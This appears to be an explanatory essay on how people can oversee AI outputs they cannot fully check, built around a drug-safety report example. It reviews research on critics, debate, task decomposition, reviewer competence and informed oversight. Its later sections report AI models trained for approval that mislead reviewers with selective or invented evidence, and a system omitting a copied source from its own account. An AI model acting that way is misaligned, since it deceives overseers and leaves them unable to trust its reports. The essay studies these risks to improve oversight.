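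In Wen and colleagues' tests of AI critics on difficult questions, one model found the right answer 13.6% of the time when both answers it reviewed were wrong, and another did so 1.1% of the time. When one answer was right and the other wrong, they succeeded 42% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Higher levels of review didn't help. Two levels up, the models recovered from a pair of wrong inputs in only 2.7% and 1.3% of cases. Wen and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for people, which would show whether human critics can find an error that both people below them missed.

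Nobody in these experiments had a reason to mislead anyone. The researchers asked both people and models for clear and honest reasoning. But an AI system that has learned to win approval might write critiques that are easy to agree with, whether or not they are right.

### Splitting the work into parts

Another way to make the board's task easier is to divide the report into pieces small enough for someone to check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an idealised version of this called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person gets a question and can put smaller questions to copies of herself, and each copy can do the same. If everyone works for an hour and asks ten questions, a tree with four levels of copies contains 11,111 hours of work, but the person at the top reads only ten answers. Nobody can copy people, so in practice researchers would train an AI system to approximate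 the tree.

The head could use such a tree to find out whether the medicine harms the liver. He might ask one copy how the trials measured injury, another what doctors had reported, and a third whether enough patients finished the trials. The third copy could ask others about each trial. All the copies start with the same knowledge, so none of them reviews a specialist in an unfamiliar field. But that knowledge doesn't include biostatistics, and some copies would have to spend many hours learning it.

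John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks optimism about HCH rests on a misunderstanding of why bureaucracies fail. In the ones he has worked in or around, most people mean well, junior staff have a lot of freedom, and plenty of information reaches the top. He argues that bureaucracies fail mainly because people rarely find ways to divide a problem so that the parts fit back together. Staff also misunderstand what their boss wants, even when the boss explains the whole problem.

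Wentworth also denies that checking is always easier. Judging an answer in a specialised field usually takes some knowledge of the field. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who can, either, and adding levels only moves the problem up. The head also couldn't learn what his tree had overlooked by watching it work. If no copy asks about dropouts, he will notice the omission only if he already knows that someone should have asked.

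Defenders of HCH reply that it doesn't need to be efficient. The copies could spend more than 99% of their time guarding against mistakes, with many teams working on the same question and criticising each other, as scientists do. The person at the top could pass on the question unchanged, so the answer wouldn't depend on that person dividing it well. The copies also share the same values, unlike people in a bureaucracy. And if a hand-picked team took the place of the single person, it might at least recognise when it couldn't answer a question and say so.

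These replies somewhat weaken the claim that HCH must fail. But they assume that the team at the top would know how to make the extra effort useful, and Wentworth asks for a list of everything the team would have to get right. The defenders think a good team could work much of this out as it went along. Neither side can settle the question by experiment, since nobody can build the full tree. The replies are weaker for imitations of HCH that use fewer resources, as its defenders partly concede, and weaker still for a drug company, which has only three reviewers and can't copy them.

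*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised a related worry before this dispute began. It suggested that an AI system could set goals for sub-agents, so that people would need to give feedback only to the top-level agent. It added that the sub-agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as that agent might not serve a person's.

### Every part right and the whole wrong

The dropout error shows how a report can fail even though every part passes its check. Suppose 1,000 patients in a trial get the medicine and another 1,000 get a placebo. In the medicine group 200 patients leave early, compared with 20 in the placebo group. The company splits the analysis into four parts and gives each to a different checker.

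| Part | Result | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Count the injuries found at the final visit | 8 on the medicine, 8 on placebo | Matches the clinic records |
| Count the patients who started treatment | 1,000 in each group | Matches the enrolment list |
| Divide injuries by patients | 0.8% in each group | The arithmetic is right |
| State the conclusion | No difference in risk | Follows from the two rates |

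Patients who left early never had a final visit, so the first part couldn't count any of their injuries. The second part still includes those patients in the total. Together, the two parts treat everyone who left as uninjured, though that assumption appears in neither. If 12 of the 200 who left the medicine group had liver injuries, and nobody who left the placebo group did, the true rates are 2% for the medicine group and 0.8% for the placebo group.

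Someone who compared the first two parts could find the error, so the company could also have people check how the parts fit together. Four parts have only six pairs to compare, but an eighty-page report with 40 sections has 780, and some errors will appear only when someone compares three sections at once. A good statistician would know which few comparisons matter, but the company split up the report so that it wouldn't have to rely on someone who understood the whole.

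In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) prove when feedback on the parts of an output is enough to train an AI system. They assume that people can give reliable feedback only on short outputs. In their example, one part of the system chooses the arguments for a long essay and another writes each of them out. If people score every part numerically, the system can learn to write good essays from those scores alone.

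This may not work if people only rank the parts. Suppose they compare two drafts of one argument, worth 2 and 1, and two drafts of another, worth 9 and 5. They will pick the better draft each time, but their rankings don't show that the second argument is worth much more than the first, which matters if the essay has room for only one. Yan and Lipton prove that for any deterministic method of learning from these rankings, there are cases where collecting more rankings never closes the gap between the system's output and the best it could produce. Someone then has to compare whole outlines as well.

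The person who compares outlines can judge them by how well the system currently writes each argument, or imagine that it writes each one perfectly. Imagining perfect execution is easier, but the system learns more slowly from it. In Yan and Lipton's bounds, halving the error that comes from the lower level takes 16 times as many comparisons of parts when the judge assumes perfect execution, compared with four times when the judge knows how well the parts turned out. A department head makes the easier, less informative judgement when approving the plan of a report on the assumption that the statistician will carry it out properly.

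The result about numerical scores would not have helped with the safety report. Yan and Lipton assume that the value of the whole is the sum of its parts' values, and that someone has already divided the task sensibly. They note that the system can only be as good as that division allows. In the trial, each of the four parts would have received full marks, so the total would have too. The work also involved no human subjects, so the proofs don't show how accurately people score.

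Splitting a task among specialists can help a company estimate how good its AI system is overall. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to do this with complementary labels, which only mark a particular answer as wrong. Suppose the system picks one of four possible causes for each liver injury. For each case, the company chooses one of the four causes at random and asks a specialist in it whether that was the cause. When the specialist says no, the ruled-out cause is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones, so a wrong answer from the system will match it a third of the time. If 10% of the system's answers in these cases match the ruled-out cause, about 30% of its answers are wrong. The company can estimate the error rate this way without finding anyone who could diagnose every case, but it still doesn't know the right answer for most patients.

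### AI critics and debaters as help for human judges

The head could also ask an AI system to criticise the draft. Readers often like such criticism. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a large AI conference that gave authors and reviewers AI-written reviews of the submitted papers. In 5,834 survey responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the AI system misread some equations and tables, and had trouble identifying which problems mattered most. A survey can't show whether readers noticed when a criticism was wrong, so experiments in which the researchers know the right answers are more useful here.

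In an early experiment, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than either the assistant or the people alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and offered a less hopeful explanation. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and trusting the assistant when they didn't. That strategy will stop helping once AI systems know everything their overseers know.

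Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model, and knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its initial answer every time.

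The model's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of those right, which gives a detection rate of 38%. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. But they also rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, so they lost more correct answers than they gained.

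Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They did better when the model's initial answer was wrong, but their overall score of 73% was not significantly different from the 69% scored by those who read no arguments. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

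Debate is a fuller version of arguing both sides, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers over several rounds and a judge picks the winner. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. The head would only have to follow an opponent's explanation of the dropout error, not find it himself. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time.

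In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single adviser.

Judges who started with the right answer still had it at the end only 49.3% of the time when the adviser argued against it. When the judge was wrong and the adviser was right, the judge switched to the right answer 74.7% of the time, so true arguments were more persuasive than false ones. Across all sessions in which the adviser was wrong, judges ended with the right answer about 37% of the time, even though they could question the AI and had only one claim to consider. That is almost the same as the detection rate in Recchia and colleagues' experiment.

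*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person judged only one debate, between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Experiment and kind of help | Right before | Right after |
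|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation with an AI model | 55% | 71% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments that tried it, but advice from a single adviser did not improve it in either. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so most of the gain for the judges who reached 57.6% only brought them up from a below-chance start. A weighted vote of several people's judgements did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of a debate carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

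Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models didn't reliably help. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

The single adviser is a weak baseline for debate because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. A company would want to know whether debate does better than accepting its AI system's answer. If the system is right 95% of the time, a judge who is right 70% of the time after a debate will lower accuracy by overruling it whenever they disagree. Recchia and colleagues compared both conversation and arguments for both sides with accepting the AI's answer, and neither did better.

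These experiments also gave the judges a question and two possible answers, one of which was right, but the head has to review eighty pages without such a question. An AI debater could help him a great deal if it noticed the dropout error and directed him to table 9. But if both debaters are copies of the model that wrote the draft, they may miss the error too, and could spend all three rounds arguing about something else.

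## What a reviewer needs in order to judge an output

The most an AI critic can do for the department head is direct him to table 9. He still has to understand what he finds there, want to act on it, and be able to hold back the report. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, build a definition of effective oversight from requirements like these. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to reduce it reliably. On their account, a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

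- Causal power means that she can change the system, or at least what happens because of it.
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control means that she can choose any of the actions open to her and then carry it out.
- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests their proper weight as she does so.

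### Three conditions out of four

Suppose the statistician finds the dropout error and reports it, but the company's software files the draft with the regulator on Friday whatever she writes. She lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues would call her "reject" button a pseudo-option, because it only seems to influence the outcome. If the board can delay the report only by losing millions in sales, that option is unattractive, but the board still has causal power.

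The board lacks the epistemic access it needs. Its members can stop the report, are alert, and want patients to be safe, but their one-page summary doesn't mention dropouts. They could do this job effectively without perfect knowledge, but they need to know more than the summary includes.

Sterz and colleagues illustrate self-control with the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles. She has a stop button, knows when to press it and wants to prevent accidents, but she is thinking about dinner when a vehicle leaves the road. The fault lies mostly with whoever designed the job, because the work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

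A reviewer needs good intentions. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system, for example, might override it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Milder conflicts are probably more common. A hiring manager who must both correct unfairness and pick the strongest candidates may neglect the first duty for the second. Rules meant to make people careful can also backfire. A reviewer who has to file a report each time she overrides the system may let a doubtful output through to avoid justifying herself.

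Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of four conditions. A competent reviewer is more likely to gain epistemic access and use her power well, but she can be competent in general and still lack epistemic access to the report she is reviewing. They also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. They expect domain expertise to help with causal power and epistemic access but not with the other two conditions. Training is the only factor they expect to help with all four. These expectations are based on reasoning, and nobody has tested them as a set.

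Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions in the definition also make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. The board doesn't seem responsible for missing the dropout error, because it had no way of knowing about it. But it can be responsible for agreeing to review the report from one page, because it knew that was all it had and could have asked for more. Reviewers therefore don't necessarily avoid responsibility by reading less. The law may judge the matter differently, and Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account as a legal blueprint.

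They define effectiveness for one person, but a review chain can divide the conditions among several people. When the statistician has found an error, she has the knowledge and the board has the power to act on it. Together they have everything they need, provided her knowledge reaches the board in a form it can use.

The definition also doesn't specify how much knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues left this vague on purpose, because overseeing a factory robot requires a different amount than reviewing a safety report. A company therefore has to test its reviewers, since it can't tell from the definition alone whether they qualify.

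### Having the information, noticing it and understanding it

Gaube and colleagues break the monitoring side of epistemic access into three steps, each of which can fail on its own. The reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly.

The board fails at the first step because the information about dropouts never reaches it. The head may have the draft but fail at the second step because the relevant line is in a footnote on page 61. Even if he notices that one table has 412 patients and another has 377, he can still fail at the third step by mistaking the difference for a typo.

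As a hypothetical example, if the head has the information for 90% of errors, notices it in 70% of those cases and understands it in 60% of the cases he notices, he catches 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38% of errors. Giving him every file the company owns would raise this only to 42%, while teaching him enough statistics to understand 90% of what he notices would raise it to 57%. The extra files could even make him catch fewer errors, because the crucial line is harder to notice among 5,000 pages than among 80.

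Companies may be tempted to work on the first step, giving reviewers information, because dashboards, logs, confidence scores and explanations of how the system reached its answer are the easiest things to buy. Gaube and colleagues caution that explanations and transparency don't guarantee that anyone understands the system or intervenes reliably. They also note that the information can arrive too late to act on, or be scattered across several systems so that nobody sees it together.

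Time constrains all three steps. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The experts had a sample solution, 82 answers and 20 minutes, which is about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answers the AI system tended to grade badly. The second approach requires knowledge of the system's weaknesses, which a new overseer lacks. Faas and colleagues studied how people experience the work, so we can't tell from their results which approach catches the most errors.

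### When experience makes a judgement reliable

Reviewers sometimes, but not always, learn to interpret what they see by doing the job for years. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when this happens. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, and Klein had spent his studying firefighters and others whose intuition works. They expected to disagree about a lot, but they agreed on two conditions for learning this kind of skill from experience.

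First, the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that correlate with the outcome. Second, the person must have an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care work under both conditions. Some could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. They couldn't at first explain how, but when researchers questioned them about particular cases, they described cues, some of which were not in the medical literature.

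Reviewers can't always explain their judgments, which is a mild problem for multi-level review. A skilled statistician might feel that a draft is wrong before she can say why, but she can pass on to her supervisor only what she can put into words.

Reviewing code that comes with automated tests meets both conditions fairly well. A programmer reads a change written by an AI system, guesses whether it works, runs the tests and sees the results within minutes. She can do this thousands of times a year, and should become good at predicting which changes will fail. But she is learning to predict test results, so if the tests reject correct solutions, as many did in SWE-bench Verified, or miss silent defects, her intuition will be wrong in the same ways.

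Suppose an AI system writes a forecast of how a pension reform will affect employment over ten years. A reviewer who waited for each result before judging the next forecast would get feedback three times in a 35-year career. Faster feedback might not help much either. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasting as close to a zero-validity environment, one in which nothing visible today predicts the outcome. They rely on research by Philip Tetlock, who found that highly educated experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. An economist can still check this year's employment figures, the arithmetic and whether earlier reforms had the effects described in the forecast, but she shouldn't sign a statement that its conclusion is right.

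She should also be slow to overrule the forecast on instinct. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgements with mechanical ones such as statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, people did better in eight, and there was no difference in 65. The formulas were still often wrong, but they have the advantage when cues are weak because they apply those cues consistently.

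| Work under review | Are there valid cues? | Does the reviewer get feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Code with good tests | Yes | Within minutes |
| Drug-safety report | Yes, such as uneven dropout between groups | After years, if at all |
| Ten-year policy forecast | Few or none for the outcome | After ten years |

For the safety report, only feedback is missing. The company can create some by having the statistician review old reports whose errors are now known, or drafts with errors planted in them, but no amount of practice would help a reviewer judge the forecast.

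Ordinary review can also give feedback that teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for this. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease to the people he suspected. Similarly, when the head raises a false alarm, the statistician comes to his office and explains why he was wrong, but nobody comes when he misses an error. If he learns from experience, he will flag less.

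Reviewers can't rely on their own confidence to tell them when they lack the skill to judge an output. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one, and that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, even when its quality is poor. This is worrying for reviewers of AI outputs, because a language model can easily write eighty pages that are consistent with each other. Kahneman and Klein also describe expertise as "fractionated", meaning that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Knowing that someone is an experienced statistician therefore doesn't settle whether she can review a particular statistical draft.

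Their conditions apply to intuition, but a reviewer can also work slowly through a checklist or redo a calculation. Poor feedback is less damaging to this kind of review, though the reviewer still needs some sense of which calculation to redo. A change in the AI system can also make old cues worthless. If clumsy writing used to go with careless statistics, reviewers will have learned to slow down when they see it. After an update that makes every draft fluent, the careless ones will no longer stand out.

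### How a non-expert can judge an expert

The head can't acquire ten years of practice in biostatistics before Friday. Suppose the statistician tells him that the draft mishandles dropouts, and the AI system replies, with three paragraphs of justification, that it doesn't. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to decide which of two experts to believe:

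1. the arguments each expert gives
2. whether other experts agree
3. what other experts think of their expertise, including their formal qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records.

Arguments help the head directly if he can follow them, but much of an expert's argument consists of claims that only another expert could check. Arguments can also help him indirectly. If the statistician answers every point the system makes, and the system never answers hers, he has some reason to think that she knows more, even if he can't judge the points. Goldman thinks quick, smooth replies might also be a sign of expertise but calls them problematic, since skilled debaters can give them without knowing the subject. The head can't learn anything from such replies when they come from a language model, because it answers quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong.

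Goldman uses probability to show why agreement adds less than it seems to. Suppose the head thinks a report has an 80% chance of being sound, or odds of 4 to 1. A first reviewer approves 90% of sound reports and 50% of unsound ones. When she approves the report, he should multiply his odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises them to 7.2 to 1, a probability of 88%.

Now a second reviewer approves it too. For his approval, the relevant ratio is

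(chance that he agrees with her when the report is sound) / (chance that he agrees with her when it is unsound)

If the second reviewer agrees with her on 95% of sound reports and 95% of unsound ones, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 88%. It would also stay there if he agreed with her on only 40% of each. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If he instead agreed with her on 95% of the sound reports and 60% of the unsound ones, the probability would rise to 92%.

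The second reviewer can be useful without working in isolation. Goldman allows that he might listen to the first reviewer's reasons, look for objections she hadn't considered, and agree only after answering them. The department head should be doing roughly this. A board that approves whatever he recommends is a reflector, so its approval adds nothing to his.

Qualifications are a form of agreement, because experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts that those experts consider basic. An interest or bias is often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap could partly reflect which drugs the companies chose to study, but a careful reader would still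 want to know who funded a study. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to detect from outside.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Novices can use them even though checking an expert's past answers can take expertise, because some answers become easy to check with time. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An outsider who has seen someone make many such predictions correctly can infer that she has relevant knowledge, without learning how she makes them. Once a few people have proved themselves in this way, they can vouch for others.

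Not everyone finds this approach promising. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute for themselves but, as its title suggests, argues for abandoning the problem Goldman set out to solve. The head can't abandon it, because he has to sign or refuse.

Goldman was writing about human experts. When one of the experts is an AI system, his five kinds of evidence change in value.

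| Evidence | What survives when the expert is an AI system |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Steps that the reviewer can check for himself; fluency and speed count for nothing |
| Agreement | Very little from copies of the same model; more from different models or from people |
| Ratings and qualifications | Test scores, but only for tasks like those in the test, and only if the answer key is right |
| Interests and biases | The developer's wish to sell the system, and any tendency to please that training has produced |
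| Track record | Most of it, if the version and the kind of task stay the same |

We can infer more from a person's medical degree than from a model's high score on a medical exam, because we know roughly what else a person who passes the exam can do and don't have the same experience with AI systems. A track record, by contrast, can be easier to obtain for a system than for a person. The company could have its system draft reports on 300 old medicines whose side effects are now well known, and count the errors. It would have to make sure that the system hadn't learned the answers in training, and repeat the test after each major update. This wouldn't help with the pension forecast, since the company would need to test the system on ten-year periods that were already over but whose outcomes the system didn't know.

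### Experience from another field

The director of a large science project, such as a giant telescope, regularly has to make technical decisions in sciences where he has never done research, and the scientists who do that research have to accept them. Sociologists who interviewed two such directors attributed their success to interactional expertise and referred expertise. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a specialty competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes, defines referred expertise as applying expertise from one domain indirectly within another, with the example of a physicist who runs a telescope project.

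The physicist doesn't know how to polish a mirror, but he has run experiments that came in late and over budget. He knows that a first estimate leaves things out, and that someone who has really solved a problem can usually say what went wrong along the way. *Expertise revisited II* later divided referred expertise into technical referred expertise and referred discrimination. The names suggest that the first means carrying over technical know-how, and the second means carrying over the ability to judge people and their claims.

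Our department head might have something similar. If he once ran customer surveys, he will know that the people who don't reply are often the unhappy ones. So even if he knows no biostatistics, he could ask what happened to the patients who left the trial.

This is limited evidence, because two interviews with people who reached the top of their profession can't show how often referred expertise fails, and nobody counted the errors these directors missed. The auditors who reviewed papers from an unfamiliar industry also had plenty of relevant experience, but they were not effective at finding errors. They may have done worse because they had only a file to read, while a director can question his specialists for months and learn whose estimates to trust.

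Experience gained from reviewing other work is even less reliable when the output comes from an AI system. A manager who has spent twenty years working with human specialists expects someone who handles a difficult analysis correctly to get the patient count right too. A language model can get the analysis right and the count wrong, so the manager may look for errors in the wrong place.

### When the system knows something the reviewer doesn't

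Paul Christiano described a difficulty he called the informed oversight problem. Someone who trains an AI system by rewarding good outputs has to be able to tell which outputs are good. She may fail at this even if she is more intelligent than the system, because the system may have used information about a particular output that she lacks.

For example, suppose a teacher asks a system for an original essay, and it copies four pages from an obscure book. Even if she writes better than the system, she needs to know about the book to see that the essay is worthless. If she doesn't, she gives it the same mark as an original essay of the same quality, and in Goldman's terms her approval has a ratio of 1. If copying is also easier than writing, training on her marks will produce a system that copies.

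The same thing could happen at the drug company without anyone intending it. Retraining the drafting system on the reviewers' corrections would leave the errors they can't see in place, but training it on their approvals could make those errors more common. Reports that count dropouts as uninjured may have cleaner tables and firmer conclusions, so reviewers who don't check dropouts may approve those reports slightly more often.

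If a reviewer asks the system to show how it produced an output, she also needs a way to check what it shows her. The teacher could ask for the essay's sources, but that list is another output, and the system can leave the book off it. She would need to check the list against what the system actually did, using something like a record of the files it opened. That record would help less if the system had memorised the book during training.

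*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval has this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard method that rewards a model for outputs people are likely to approve. The researchers used it to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct.

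After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone, the trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people tried on them.

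The experiment used 2024 models and gave reviewers little time, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often people miss errors in the outputs of current systems. It does show that reviewers can become less accurate even when their own abilities haven't changed. Later studies give little reason to think that people have become better at judging outputs. In the two 2025 experiments on AI advice described in the last section, people usually failed to reach the right answer when the AI was wrong. Those experiments didn't compare models before and after training, so they can't show how much of the difficulty came from training for approval.

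Higher-level reviewers won't fix this if they learn about the output only from the reviewers who were misled. The table lists what a reviewer needs and shows how much of it people at lower levels can provide.

| What the reviewer needs | Can the level below supply it? |
|---|---|
| Causal power | No. The organisation has to grant the authority to stop an output, and the time to use it. |
| The relevant information | Mostly. The level below can pass on data and calculations, but it also chooses what to leave out. |
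| Noticing the problem | Only for problems that it has noticed itself. |
| Understanding the problem | In part. It can explain, but the reviewer needs some knowledge to tell a good explanation from a bad one. |
| Self-control | No. This depends on workload, rest and how the job is designed. |
| Fitting intentions | No. Good notes can't remove a reviewer's conflict of interest. |
| Valid cues | No. The task either has them or doesn't. |
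| Feedback to learn from | In part. It can record outcomes and report errors it finds later, but someone else has to reveal the errors that both levels missed. |
| Evidence that the level below is reliable | Not by its own word. The reviewer needs a track record that someone else has checked. |
| What the AI system knows about its output | Only if the level below found it out, which the reviewer may have no way to confirm. |

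## How a claim of competence can be tested, and what the law requires

The department head can't rely on the statistician's own word that she is a good reviewer, and the board can't rely on the head's. Companies usually have only claims of competence, in the form of job titles, degrees, training certificates and signatures. When they have to document human oversight of an AI system, they tend to point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. The drug company's chart would show that the head is senior to the statistician, but not whether either of them would notice the dropout error.

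Demonstrated competence is a measured record of catching errors. Establishing it takes more work than most companies would expect, mainly because small tests provide little evidence.

### Planting known errors

Suppose the company plants ten errors in the AI system's drafts and the statistician finds eight. The best estimate of her detection rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 44% to 97%. A reviewer who catches 44% of errors would find eight or more out of ten only 2.5% of the time, and one who catches 97% would find eight or fewer about as rarely. The result is therefore consistent with her missing more than half of all errors or almost none.

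| Errors planted | Errors found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Small tests are even more misleading when a company uses them to pick its reviewers. Someone who catches half of all errors has a 5.5% chance of finding at least eight of the ten errors in a test. If twenty such people take the test, the chance that at least one of them scores that high is about two in three, and the company may then appoint that person as its top reviewer.

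The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. If 50 errors were planted in only 200 answers, the statistician would soon notice that a quarter of the answers were wrong and would search harder than she does at work, so her score would probably be too high. But if 1% of the system's answers to doctors are wrong, a separate test with 50 planted errors needs about 5,000 answers, which would take more than 400 hours to review at five minutes each.

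Planting the errors in her ordinary work is cheaper. Five a month would give 60 a year, enough to estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within roughly ten percentage points. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any she misses before the answers go to doctors. The company should also count her false alarms.

A reviewer can also score well overall despite a serious weakness. If 40 of 50 planted errors are mechanical and ten are conceptual, a statistician who finds 38 mechanical errors and two conceptual ones scores 80%. But she has missed eight of the ten conceptual errors, which, like the dropout error, require judgement.

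### Rechecking a sample of approved work

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones the AI system makes. To find real errors the statistician missed, the company can have someone recheck a random sample of the approved outputs.

In the first section's example, the statistician caught 40 errors in a year and approved 940 statements, ten of which were wrong. If a colleague rechecks 94 of the 940 and misses nothing, the colleague will find one error on average. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of ten missed errors, and a detection rate of 40 out of 50, or 80%. But about a third of the time the sample will contain no errors, and the estimated rate will be 100%. If the sample contains two, the estimate falls to 67%. Even when all 94 statements are correct, there could be nearly 30 errors among the 940.

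The colleague will miss some errors too. If she catches only half, finding one error suggests there are about two in the sample, and so about 20 missed errors among the 940 statements. The company can estimate her detection rate by planting errors in the sample, which is a good reason to use both methods together. It should also draw the sample from all the statements the statistician approved, including those the statistician was sure about.

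### Comparing confidence with results

The statistician could also write down how sure she is about each statement she approves. She is well calibrated if about 95% of the statements she calls 95% certain turn out to be sound.

This would help the head decide where to look. Suppose she is 95% sure of 100 of the 940 statements and 99.5% sure of the other 840. If she is well calibrated, there should be about five errors in the first group and four in the second. By rechecking only the first group, the head would cover more than half of the errors in about a tenth of the material. If she is overconfident, the head will leave too many errors in the other 840.

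Good calibration doesn't show that a reviewer can find errors. If 95% of statements are sound, a reviewer who gives every statement a 95% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated without reading any of them.

Audit reviewers don't do well on this test. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* examined their calibration because audit firms had begun to give more review work to seniors and staff auditors. Both ranks were overconfident, and calibration did not differ between the ranks or between mechanical and conceptual errors. The head therefore shouldn't assume that confidence becomes more trustworthy with a first promotion. The comparison did not include managers or partners, who might be better calibrated or might just be more used to expressing certainty.

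### Errors that nobody would plant

Planting errors can't test whether a reviewer would catch an error that the testers don't recognise. If nobody at the company knows that dropouts matter, nobody will plant a dropout error, and the statistician could get a perfect score without thinking about patients who dropped out.

The resulting overestimate can be large. Suppose she finds 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90%. The real drafts also contain 50 errors, but 20 of these are of a kind that neither she nor anyone else at the company recognises. If she catches 90% of the other 30, as she did in the test, and none of the 20, she finds 27 of the 50, or 54%.

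Rechecking has the same weakness if the colleague had the same training as the statistician. The company could plant errors from other sources, such as mistakes that regulators found in other companies' reports, or faults in old safety reports that emerged after the drug had been on sale for years. It could also ask a physician and a toxicologist to contribute some. These sources would still leave out errors that no one has noticed yet, and I expect those to be more common when an AI system does a kind of analysis that is new to the whole field.

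Anyone who claims that a reviewer is competent should therefore specify which errors the claim covers. "She found 40 of 50 planted errors in trial statistics, none of them about missing data" is more useful than "she is a qualified reviewer", though less impressive, because the person in charge can see that someone else should check the data on participants who dropped out.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

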